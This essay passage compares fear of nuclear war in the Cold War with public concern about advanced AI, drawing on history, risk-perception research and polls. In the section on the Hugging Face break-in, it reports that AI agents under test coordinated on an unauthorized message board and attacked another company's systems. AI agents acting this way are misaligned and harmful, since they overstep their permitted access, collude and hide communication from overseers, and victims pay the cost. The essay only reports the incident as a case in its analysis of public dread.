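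In *Emotional Choices* (2018), the political scientist Robin Markwica offers a theory that could explain why prestige outweighed fear on one occasion but not the other. He argues that a leader's response to threats depends on his identity, his norms and five emotions: fear, anger, hope, pride and humiliation. Fear can make a leader give in, while humiliation can make him resist even a threat he fully believes. A government making threats therefore has to frighten its opponent without humiliating him too much. Markwica uses the theory to explain why American threats worked on Khrushchev but failed with Saddam Hussein in 1990 and 1991. In his *Review of ‘Emotional Choices’*, Bjola notes the weight Markwica gives to Khrushchev's growing fear of nuclear escalation.

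The theory fits 1960 and 1962 well, perhaps too easily. According to a review published by the LSE, its main drawback is that another person's emotions are hard to determine. Markwica has to infer them from letters, memoirs and records of meetings. In a roundtable on H-Diplo, the political psychologist Rose McDermott questioned his choice of five emotions. Since some of the five incline a leader to give in and others to resist, one of them will probably fit whatever the leader did. A better test would be to show someone the records up to a given day and ask them to predict what the leader did next.

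The letters give less evidence of Kennedy's feelings. In his reply of 27 October, he welcomed Khrushchev's wish for a prompt solution but insisted that work on the missile bases stop first. His concession over Turkey suggests that he wanted a way out too, though by keeping it secret he avoided the public retreat that Khrushchev had to make. Both sides kept to their bargain over Cuba, although they never turned it into a formal agreement. A later memorandum in the State Department's historical records calls it implicit and "never formally buttoned down".

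### The hotline and the test ban

Of all the agreements Kennedy and Khrushchev made, the hotline is the easiest to trace to a specific scare. On 28 October, Kennedy answered Khrushchev's broadcast before the official text had reached him. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link. Slow communication had just frightened both leaders, the link was cheap, and they could install it without trusting each other.

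The test ban treaty of August 1963 is harder to attribute to dread. Protests about fallout had helped start the talks well before the missile crisis. The crisis may have helped by showing each leader that the other didn't want a war. But GCSP's *Fear as a Crisis-management Tool* points out that it also damaged their relationship, because Kennedy felt deceived. The article also says fear during the crisis taught both governments the value of confidential contacts, such as those between Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador.

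The missile crisis gave Moscow a reason to arm as well as to negotiate. It had shown how weak the Soviet position was, and by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had enough missiles to retaliate after an American attack.

### What Reagan wrote in his diary

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before its broadcast. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, he called it "powerfully done" and said it left him "greatly depressed". He couldn't say whether it would help the "anti nukes". He wrote that the country had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

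Later writers often use only part of the entry. Williams (2018) quotes most of it but cuts the sentence about the "anti nukes", which makes Reagan seem closer to the film-makers than he was. Gizmodo claims that he thought the film validated everything about his tough policy. His remark about deterrence partly supports this, but he would have had less reason to be depressed if he had felt entirely vindicated.

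On 18 November Reagan described a "most sobering experience" in the White House Situation Room. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey had briefed him on the complete American plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which the military chiefs had spent two years preparing at his request. The same day, he and Secretary of State George Shultz discussed a small group of experts who could help them open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, without being soft on them.

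He also wrote that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda, and that the administration would "take it over" and say it showed why "we must keep on doing what we're doing". So two days before the broadcast, he had found the war plan sobering and wanted to reassure Moscow, but did not plan to abandon his arms policy.

### Did Reagan reverse course?

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan's policy changed that winter. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, he described what Americans and Russians had in common by imagining an Ivan and an Anya sheltering from the rain with a Jim and a Sally. Gorbachev didn't take power until March 1985, so he can't have caused the change. Fischer attributes much of it to the film, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons.

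Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons to long before his presidency. The sequence of events gives this account considerable support.

| Date | What Reagan said or did |
|---|---|
| April 1981 | Sent the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a conciliatory handwritten letter |
| April 1982 | Began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
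| 8 March 1983 | Called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, in the same speech, hoped for the "total elimination" of nuclear arsenals |
| 23 March 1983 | Proposed a defense against missiles |
| 10 October 1983 | Watched *The Day After* |
| 18 November 1983 | Heard the war plan and discussed channels to Moscow |
| 16 January 1984 | Gave the conciliatory speech |

Reagan had already expressed his wish in March, so the film and the exercise can't have been its source. Fischer's argument is stronger if it is about Reagan's view of the Soviets. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he began to realize in the autumn of 1983 that many Soviet officials feared the United States might strike first. A leader who expects an attack builds up his forces, but if he learns that his opponent is afraid, he has a reason to offer reassurance. Lettow may therefore be right about what Reagan wanted, and Fischer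 about why he became more willing to pursue it through talks.

The speech can be explained without dread. Reagan was about to run for re-election, the freeze campaign had put him on the defensive over arms policy, and he had always said he would negotiate once the United States was stronger. The new missiles had just arrived in Europe. He also gave up little by making the speech, and arms talks did not resume until March 1985.

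### The war scare of November 1983

The story that Able Archer 83 nearly started a war began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He said the exercise, held from 7 to 11 November, made his superiors fear a real attack. An American presidential advisory board largely believed him. In a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, it concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* presents the exercise as one of two near-disasters in 1983.

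In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles used the archives of former Soviet allies to argue that there was no such scare. People who believe there was one rely heavily on RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project for detecting a surprise attack. Miles found that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project on using computers to analyze intelligence. Its designers were arguing about which warning signs to include, such as unusually full parking lots in Washington or the mass slaughter of livestock. They did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. An East German spy at NATO saw no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic business when it met on 15 November. Some Soviet-bloc forces went on alert, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons.

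This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders did not consider striking first. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and some of Miles's witnesses were officials who might not have wanted to admit to panic, but that reluctance can't explain why the alert ended when it did.

A scare that never happened could still have influenced Reagan if he believed it was real. But he did not mention the exercise in his diary entry of 18 November, and American intelligence agencies did not get Gordievsky's reports systematically until after he defected in 1985. In May 1984 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Able Archer is therefore a much weaker explanation for the January speech than the film or the briefing, both of which Reagan described at the time. Other events, including the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983, could have convinced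 him that the Soviets were paranoid.

### Missile defense as another answer

Reagan's other response to the danger was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop ways of destroying missiles in flight. Under deterrence, a president who learned of an attack could do little except retaliate. A working defense would let him save people instead. When he announced the program, Reagan guessed in his diary that it might take twenty years or more.

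Soviet leaders saw SDI as a threat because a missile shield helps a country that attacks first much more than one that is attacked. Both sides had limited their defenses in 1972 for the same reason. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and an American shield stops 90% of incoming warheads. If the Soviets fire all of them first, 100 get through, which is more than enough to ruin the United States. If the Americans strike first and destroy 900 warheads on the ground, the Soviets can fire only 100 in reply, and ten get through.

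Miles reports that Soviet-bloc planners feared this combination because the United States was also building highly accurate new missiles. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Shultz that the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive". Reagan offered to share the technology, which suggests he did want to protect both sides. Moscow didn't believe him, and his attempt to escape his own fear frightened the people he needed to negotiate with.

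### Chernobyl, Reykjavik and the 1987 treaty

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. In a television address on 14 May, Gorbachev said the accident showed what an abyss nuclear war would open, and he extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. Twenty years later he wrote that Chernobyl had opened his eyes like nothing else.

Gorbachev was already pursuing disarmament before the Chernobyl accident. He had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and, in January 1986, proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. He also badly wanted to cut military spending. The accident may have made the nuclear danger more real to him, and it gave him a good argument at home, since the Soviet state had struggled to cope with a single burning reactor. GCSP cites Chernobyl as an example of fear speeding up international law. Within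 five months of the accident, governments adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping with them, though these were far more modest than disarmament.

Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. They discussed deep cuts in long-range weapons and then the elimination of all nuclear weapons, which alarmed many of Reagan's advisers and allies. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan would not agree. Reagan repeated his offer to share the technology, but Gorbachev doubted it because the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

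In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to deal with intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI. That December, he and Reagan signed a treaty to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles and allow inspections on each other's territory. Both sides had ordinary military reasons to sign. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Western Europe had been within range of Soviet SS-20s for a decade. These interests explain why the two governments started with these weapons, but dread is a more plausible reason why Reagan and Gorbachev had been willing to discuss getting rid of all the others.

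### When dread made a difference

These leaders' fear seems to have affected arms control when they had the authority to act on it, a counterpart who shared it and a proposal both sides could carry out. Malenkov was afraid, but he was losing power, and his rivals used his frankness about nuclear war to help remove him. Khrushchev had the authority in 1962 and could withdraw the missiles from Cuba without Castro's agreement.

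Two leaders can also fear nuclear war at the same time and still fail to reach an agreement. In June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a former American ambassador that war might come through "miscalculation", and he called this danger a common foe. Reagan had been saying for a year that a nuclear war must never be fought. But Andropov was seriously ill and not seen in public after August, each government blamed the other for the tension, and neither had an offer on the European missiles that the other would accept. The Soviet negotiators walked out that November. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev shared the fear and had the authority to make a deal, but nobody had a proposal that dealt with SDI.

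This pattern rests on a few cases whose outcomes are already known, so other conditions, including luck, may have mattered just as much. Dread was also slow to take effect. Khrushchev had been afraid of nuclear war for about eight years when he sent missiles to Cuba, and he withdrew them only when war seemed possible within days.

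## Whether nuclear war was easier to dread than advanced AI

Kennedy and Khrushchev had briefings on what a nuclear war would do to their countries, and each knew who would fire the missiles. Nobody can describe an AI catastrophe in that much detail. Nuclear war therefore seems easier to dread, and people might be less calm about AI if it had caused a disaster like Hiroshima and had an image like the mushroom cloud.

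The hypothesis that nuclear war was easier to dread than advanced AI could mean that it felt worse than AI does when somebody brought it up, or that it came to mind more often. In surveys from the 1980s, most adults said they seldom thought about nuclear war, which counts against the idea that it was often on their minds.

### How people judge a risk

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized a line of research called the psychometric paradigm. Researchers asked people to rate a long list of hazards in several ways, such as how well they could control each one, how new it was, and whether it could kill many people at once. Some of these ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers could reduce most of them to two dimensions.

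Dread risk covers a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, a gut feeling of dread, and an unfair split between who bears the risk and who benefits. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to cause harm. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

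Driving kills Americans every day, but Helen, the bookkeeper outside Pittsburgh, controls her own car, and a crash kills only a few people. By this account, she should dread nuclear war much more than driving. But she could give nuclear war the highest possible dread score on the questionnaire and then not think about it again for a month, so a high score doesn't imply high salience.

AI is new and hard to understand, so it should score high on unknown risk, and it also has some features of dread risk. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 67% of Americans thought AI would have consequences beyond our control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government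 to keep AI under human control.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies Slovic's ideas to AI, using a national survey by the Pew Research Center. It sorts Americans into groups by how they see AI's risks and benefits, then compares the groups' attitudes to driving safety. A direct test of the hypothesis would instead have the same people rate AI and nuclear war on the same scales. The article notes that people who find one technology threatening tend to fear others too, so some of the people who dreaded the bomb may now dread AI.

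### Seven differences

| Feature | Nuclear war | Advanced AI | Easier to dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past instance with survivors | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing comparable | Nuclear war |
| Single image | The mushroom cloud | Mostly robots from films | Nuclear war |
| Onset | Half an hour's warning or less | Sudden or gradual, depending on whom you ask | Nuclear war, if AI's harm is gradual |
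| Enemy | The Soviet Union | AI companies, rival countries or the systems themselves | Nuclear war |
| Daily benefits to the user | None | Help with research, writing and other work | Nuclear war |
| Expert agreement on the mechanism | Physicists knew what the bomb would do | Researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, or whether it could | Unclear |
| Official drills | Sirens, school drills and shelters | None for the general public | Unclear |

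Most of the features favor the hypothesis, but several are weaker than they look.

PopMatters' *Today's AI Sublime Was Forged in Cold War Cinema's Atomic Monsters* contrasts the flashes and ruins of atomic films with an anxiety about AI that is "disquietingly formless". But fiction has supplied images of hostile machines for decades. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told AP-NORC's interviewers about *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". His main concern, though, was losing his job, and he could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

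Theusch is only one man, but his answers suggest that an image has to be believable to frighten people. He knows the road, but the robots come from a movie. The giant ants in *Them!* were no more realistic than the Terminator, but the film's audience knew that the bomb was real. Even so, the mushroom cloud didn't give most people a vivid idea of nuclear war, judging by the vague answers Fiske heard in Pittsburgh.

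Nuclear missiles were no help to Helen in everyday tasks such as keeping her ledger, but her son, who was fourteen in 1983 and is now 57, has an AI system that drafts his letters at work. Its usefulness might make AI harder for him to dread. In a national survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But this may be because people who distrust AI avoid it. Use has also spread without the public as a whole becoming less worried. According to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), the share of Americans who research topics with AI rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

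An enemy gives people somebody to fear, but during the Cold War that fear often became a reason to build more weapons. China could become the same kind of enemy in the case of AI. So far the public seems unconvinced. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. People may find it hard to think of a company as an enemy when they use its product every day, but only 27% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

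Disagreement among experts could make AI either more or less frightening. PopMatters dismisses a war with Terminator-like machines as fantasy, at least for now, whereas Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who hears both may wait for the experts to agree before worrying. But according to Slovic, people find a hazard more alarming when scientists don't understand it.

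Official drills reminded people of the danger, and Boyer thought the emphasis on civil defense made them more anxious. But a recent poll suggests that people can take nuclear war seriously without having done the drills. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Among adults under 30, who grew up after the Cold War, 61% chose nuclear war, compared with 56% of those aged 65 or over, many of whom would have done the drills at school.

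### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

In the whole sample, 55% chose nuclear war and 16% chose robots or AI. This is the fairest comparison of the two threats because the same people judged both at the same time. But the question was about likelihood, so it doesn't show which threat frightened them more. It also compares AI with the nuclear threat of 2025, when there was no Soviet Union. And because people could choose only three threats, someone worried about AI might still have picked nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

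*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in May and June 2026, about extinction and their priorities. In another survey that spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans about their feelings as well as their concerns. Poll results on AI depend heavily on the question asked, as they did on nuclear war.

| What the question measured | Result | Source |
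|---|---|---|
| General concern | 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI | Newsmax |
| Feelings, chosen from a list | 47% felt concerned and 23% scared | YouGov |
| Concern about extinction | 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| Belief in extinction | 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause it | Jain |
| Rank among other issues | 6% of voters put AI in their top two | Jain |

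In a Pew survey reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Someone who is worried about AI but even more excited about it would count as concerned in the Quinnipiac poll but not in Pew's.

Concern about extinction also depends on wording. In a separate 2026 survey, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who were concerned about AI doing so. Sampling error could explain the four-point gap, but the broader question should have produced a much higher figure, because it covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. People apparently don't think through the possible technologies when they hear the word, and it takes a specific danger to bring out their concern.

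None of these published results show how often people worry about AI, though YouGov asked how often they use it. Without a yearly question like the one high-school seniors answered about nuclear war, nobody can say whether people worry about AI more or less often than they once worried about the bomb.

The evidence on how AI ranks is better. In YouGov's spring survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio), 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 45% about the replacement of human jobs, compared with 18% about extinction. A decline of oversight is a milder version of the loss of control that many people who warn of extinction fear. People seem more worried about losing some control over decisions than about where a complete loss of control might lead.

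The closest nuclear counterpart to Jain's 6% is the 2% of Americans who put nuclear war among the country's top two or three problems in 1969. Ten years earlier, 64% had named war as the most urgent. AI is about as salient as nuclear war was in a quiet year, and far less salient than war was at its peak. Even this comparison may overstate concern about extinction, because a voter who names AI may be thinking about jobs.

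### Calm with and without a mushroom cloud

According to Jain, 25% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it as an important issue. They made up more than 90% of those who thought extinction likely. The piece's title says these voters "don't care", which is too strong, because a voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. Unless the question set a date, some of them may also have been thinking of the distant future.

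Still, this mismatch is much like the one Fiske found in the 1980s. People then seldom worried about nuclear war, even though they had Hiroshima, the mushroom cloud, the Soviet Union and the school drills to remind them of it. So a lack of such reminders can't be the main reason people seldom put AI first among their worries.

Inattention and a sense of powerlessness explain the calm about AI at least as well. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," though Helen could have said the same about the missiles in Germany.

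The features in the table may affect the peaks of fear more than its ordinary level. News of fallout, a crisis over Berlin or missiles in Cuba could keep people thinking about nuclear war for weeks or months. If AI had no comparable reminders, concern about it might never rise so sharply, even if it were just as high in ordinary years.

A simpler explanation for low dread is that many people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. In YouGov's survey, 38% were not very concerned or not at all concerned about extinction, and another 18% weren't sure. If people think the risk is tiny, their calm needs no further explanation, and if they are right, it is reasonable. To find out whether AI is harder to dread, researchers would have to compare how people feel about a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe that they consider equally likely. Suppose Helen's son thinks each has a 10% chance of killing him.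 If the thought of the war upsets him much more, the features probably make a difference. A poll that only finds more dread of nuclear war can't show this, because people also think nuclear war is more likely.

People may give low estimates of the risk from AI partly because they have heard little about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study at Harvard University, compared the answers of 89 people before and after an event on the subject. Their average estimate of the risk rose by six percentage points. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, the average rose by twelve points. Before the event, familiarity with the subject had made no clear difference to the estimates.

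People who attend an event about existential risk are not typical, and the study had no comparison group. It also measured beliefs rather than feelings. Surveys of the public are mixed too. In a late 2024 YouGov poll described by MarketingProfs, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Learning about AI may have worried them, or they may have read more about it because they were already worried.

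### Did the Hugging Face break-in frighten people?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

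If Slovic is right, an incident like this could have effects far beyond the damage it does. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 killed nobody at the time but did enormous harm to the nuclear industry, because people took it as a sign of worse to come. He argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can have this effect, while a train crash that kills many people may not, because people think they understand trains. AI is unfamiliar too, and the break-in was a real example of something people had mostly seen in films.

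Annenberg's survey has the best baseline. Its researchers interviewed Americans in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The second round ended the day before OpenAI identified its agents. The share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative had gone from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The survey could detect a change in opinion, since opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. A data center near home, like strontium in milk, is easier to object to than a danger nobody can see.

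Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) is less useful here because its interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August. Some people answered before the news and some after, so the overall results can't show what difference the news made.

Between Reuters/Ipsos polls in August and September, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The August poll also came after the break-in was public, so it can't serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of that news. By September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger of extinction, and major AI companies were calling for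 a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed. Any of this could have raised the figure. People can also think AI is bad for society without being afraid of it.

Comparing results from different pollsters would be worse. In May, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, AP-NORC's figure was 64%. Anyone who read these figures as a trend would conclude that the break-in had calmed people down. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* warns that comparable long-term data on opinions about AI are rare.

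The YouGov question about the end of the human race is one of the few with results from several years. In 2023, 46% of Americans said they were concerned. The figure was 36% in late 2024, rose during 2025, and reached 45% in the spring of 2026. It had already moved by about ten points in each direction before any of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A result of 50% this autumn could just be a continuation of the earlier rise.

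None of these polls can show whether the break-in raised dread. Annenberg could come closest by interviewing the same people a third time, asking how often they had worried about AI and whether they had heard about the break-in. If worry rose more among those who had heard, that would be some evidence. But, as with *The Day After*, people who had missed the break-in itself would probably have picked up some of the alarm around it. The researchers would also need to interview them again some months later, because fear of nuclear war usually faded once news coverage declined.

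## Uses of the nuclear precedent in the AI debate

*The Day After* frightened its viewers briefly and barely changed their opinions. Some people alarmed about AI still want a film that will do for AI what they think *The Day After* did for nuclear weapons. Their best candidate is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Employees of AI companies have also begun to warn the public, much as physicians did in the early 1980s. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI.

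### A *Day After* for AI

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who both appear in *The AI Doc*, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology. In the center's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Raskin recalled that he and Harris had been calling for "a Day After for AI" for a couple of years. He wanted a moment when "all mammals feel the same thing at the same time". Their account of *The Day After*, the 1983 film, is only partly right.

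| Claim about *The Day After* | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It was the most-watched television event in history (Harris) | Its audience of 80 to 100 million was a record only for a television film |
| Reagan wrote that we must do all we can to prevent a nuclear war (Raskin) | He did, but he also wrote that the country had to have a deterrent |
| It taught Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war (Raskin) | Reagan had been saying so in public since April 1982 |
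| It crystallized a mass movement (Harris) | The freeze movement's great march came in June 1982, and the film set off no new wave of activism |
| It helped lead to the 1987 treaty (Harris) | This is possible, but the treaty also depended on Gorbachev and on the new American missiles in Europe |

Raskin left out the deterrent, which made Reagan sound like a convert. Harris was more careful, saying that the film "wasn't the magic bullet that solved everything". But the science program StarTalk called an episode about *The Day After* and the 1983 thriller *WarGames* "How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War".

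Harris has a better argument that doesn't depend on Reagan. He thinks a film can create common knowledge, meaning that people know about a danger and know that others know. A woman who is worried about AI may keep quiet because her family talks only about how useful it is. Swedish teenagers in the 1980s were in a similar position, since most didn't know how worried adults were about nuclear war. A film that everybody watches could correct such misunderstandings, especially if people watch it on the same evening and talk about it the next day.

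People who share an emotion may still want different things. The Levys and the Bartons came away from *The Day After* surer of opposite views, and *The AI Doc* leaves even more room for disagreement. Daniel Kwan, one of its producers, said that nuclear war has "one basic worst case scenario that you could depict", whereas AI could fill a million movies. The film-makers therefore built the story around the co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. He interviews more than 40 experts, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sundance Institute's *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* describes the film as a tug-of-war between "apocalyptic dread and almost utopian optimism". Optimists and pessimists could each leave thinking it supported their view.

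### A much smaller audience

*The AI Doc* took $1,271,825 at the American box office from two weeks in 786 cinemas, according to The Numbers. If a ticket cost about $12, roughly 105,000 people saw it there, fewer than one for every 700 who watched *The Day After*.

Many more people may have seen it at home. When it reached Netflix in September, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That figure counts everyone with access to the film, whether or not they watched it. Netflix's figures, in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026), show that the film was not among the ten most popular English-language films for 14 to 20 September, when the tenth had 2.2 million views. It missed the list again the following week, according to The Futon Critic, when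 the tenth had 2.5 million. So it had at most about 4.7 million Netflix views in those two weeks, and possibly far fewer. These figures leave out Peacock, Amazon and the other services that carry it.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study of viewers of *The AI Doc*. The nearest substitute is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard survey at an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees' median estimate of the risk after the event was 70%, but the average had risen by only six points, so most of them must have been worried before they arrived. A survey at a screening of the film would probably also draw mostly people who were already worried.

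The small audience for *The AI Doc* would let researchers form a proper comparison group, which they lacked for *The Day After*. They could recruit people who have never heard of *The AI Doc*, show it to a random half of them, and question everyone again six months later.

The campaign around the film gives viewers more to do than ABC did. The Center for Humane Technology's web page *The AI Doc*, meant for people who have just watched the film, offers a discussion guide, a report built on seven principles and a group called the Human Movement. Supporters can also share the film with five people or host a screening. Sandman and Valenti recommended easy, public first steps like these to the peace movement, but the seven principles would be hard to turn into a yes-or-no ballot question.

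In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, Doom Debates host Liron Shapira told Harris he worries that people hear the warning, agree with it and walk away, and then "it kind of dissipates". He asked whether Harris would go as far as supporting an off button for AI. Harris said "For sure," and then asked what that would look like. Randall Forsberg, by contrast, could tell people what a nuclear freeze would look like before she asked them to support one.

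A film can also matter through its effect on a few viewers. In *Introduction*, his preface to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists issue on doomsday films, Drollette (2026) mentions that books and films such as *On the Beach* inspired Helen Caldicott to campaign against nuclear weapons. She revived Physicians for Social Responsibility almost twenty years after that film came out. If *The AI Doc* has had such an effect, a survey of average viewers would not detect it, and it might not show for years.

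### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

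The employees are asking for less than Forsberg did with the freeze, which called for both superpowers to stop. They want governments to be able to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. A better comparison is with the effort to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, the problem that kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. A government that wants to limit AI training would first need a way to check whether other countries were limiting theirs.

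Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees didn't just ask their own companies to stop: no single company thinks it can afford to. On 8 October, Harris offered a way out. He told Democracy Now! (2026), in *The AI Doc*, that the race would change once the competitors were more afraid of everybody losing than of losing to one another. But the size of the fear is only part of the problem. A company that weighs the two dangers will slow down if

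fall in chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > rise in chance of losing the race × cost of losing

Suppose a company thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as losing the race, and puts the chance of one at 10%. If it slows down alone, its rivals carry on, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 9.9%, while its own chance of losing rises by 50 percentage points. If losing the race counts as 1 unit of harm, slowing down alone prevents 0.1 units of expected harm from catastrophe but adds 0.5 units from losing. The company therefore keeps going, although it fears a catastrophe far more than defeat. To slow down alone, it would have to think a catastrophe more than 500 times as bad as losing. If all the companies slow down together, the chance of catastrophe might fall to 5% with nobody losing ground. That would prevent 5 units of expected harm and add none, so the company would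 agree without being any more afraid than before.

Harris is right that enough fear would change the AI race, but an agreement that everyone can check would change it with much less fear. Reagan and Andropov both feared a nuclear war in 1983 but reached no agreement, because neither had an offer the other would accept.

Amodei went further in September in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which, according to the news agency ANI, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If governments are that slow, there is a good case for building the tools before anyone needs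 them.

### Engineers compared with physicians

Caldicott and her colleagues knew what blast and radiation do to a human body, but they had no special knowledge of how likely a war was. The AI employees, by contrast, can see for themselves how fast the systems are improving and how much of the research AI now does. They know much less about what an AI catastrophe would look like, because there has never been one, and their training doesn't help them predict how governments would respond.

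The physicians also had less to gain than the AI employees. Some of them let their politics affect their research on children, but they didn't sell missiles. The AI employees work for companies that sell AI, and many own shares in them. In that respect they resemble the people who built the bomb more than the doctors who opposed it. Lifton might have seen doubling in an engineer who signs a warning about AI and goes back to training models the next day. The engineer could answer that somebody else would do his job if he left.

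The risk people take by signing a warning gives some idea of how sincere they are. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a public letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. Anthropic engineers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 risked much less, because their chief executive signed it too. That letter has about a hundred times as many names as the 2024 one, but each name is weaker evidence of conviction.

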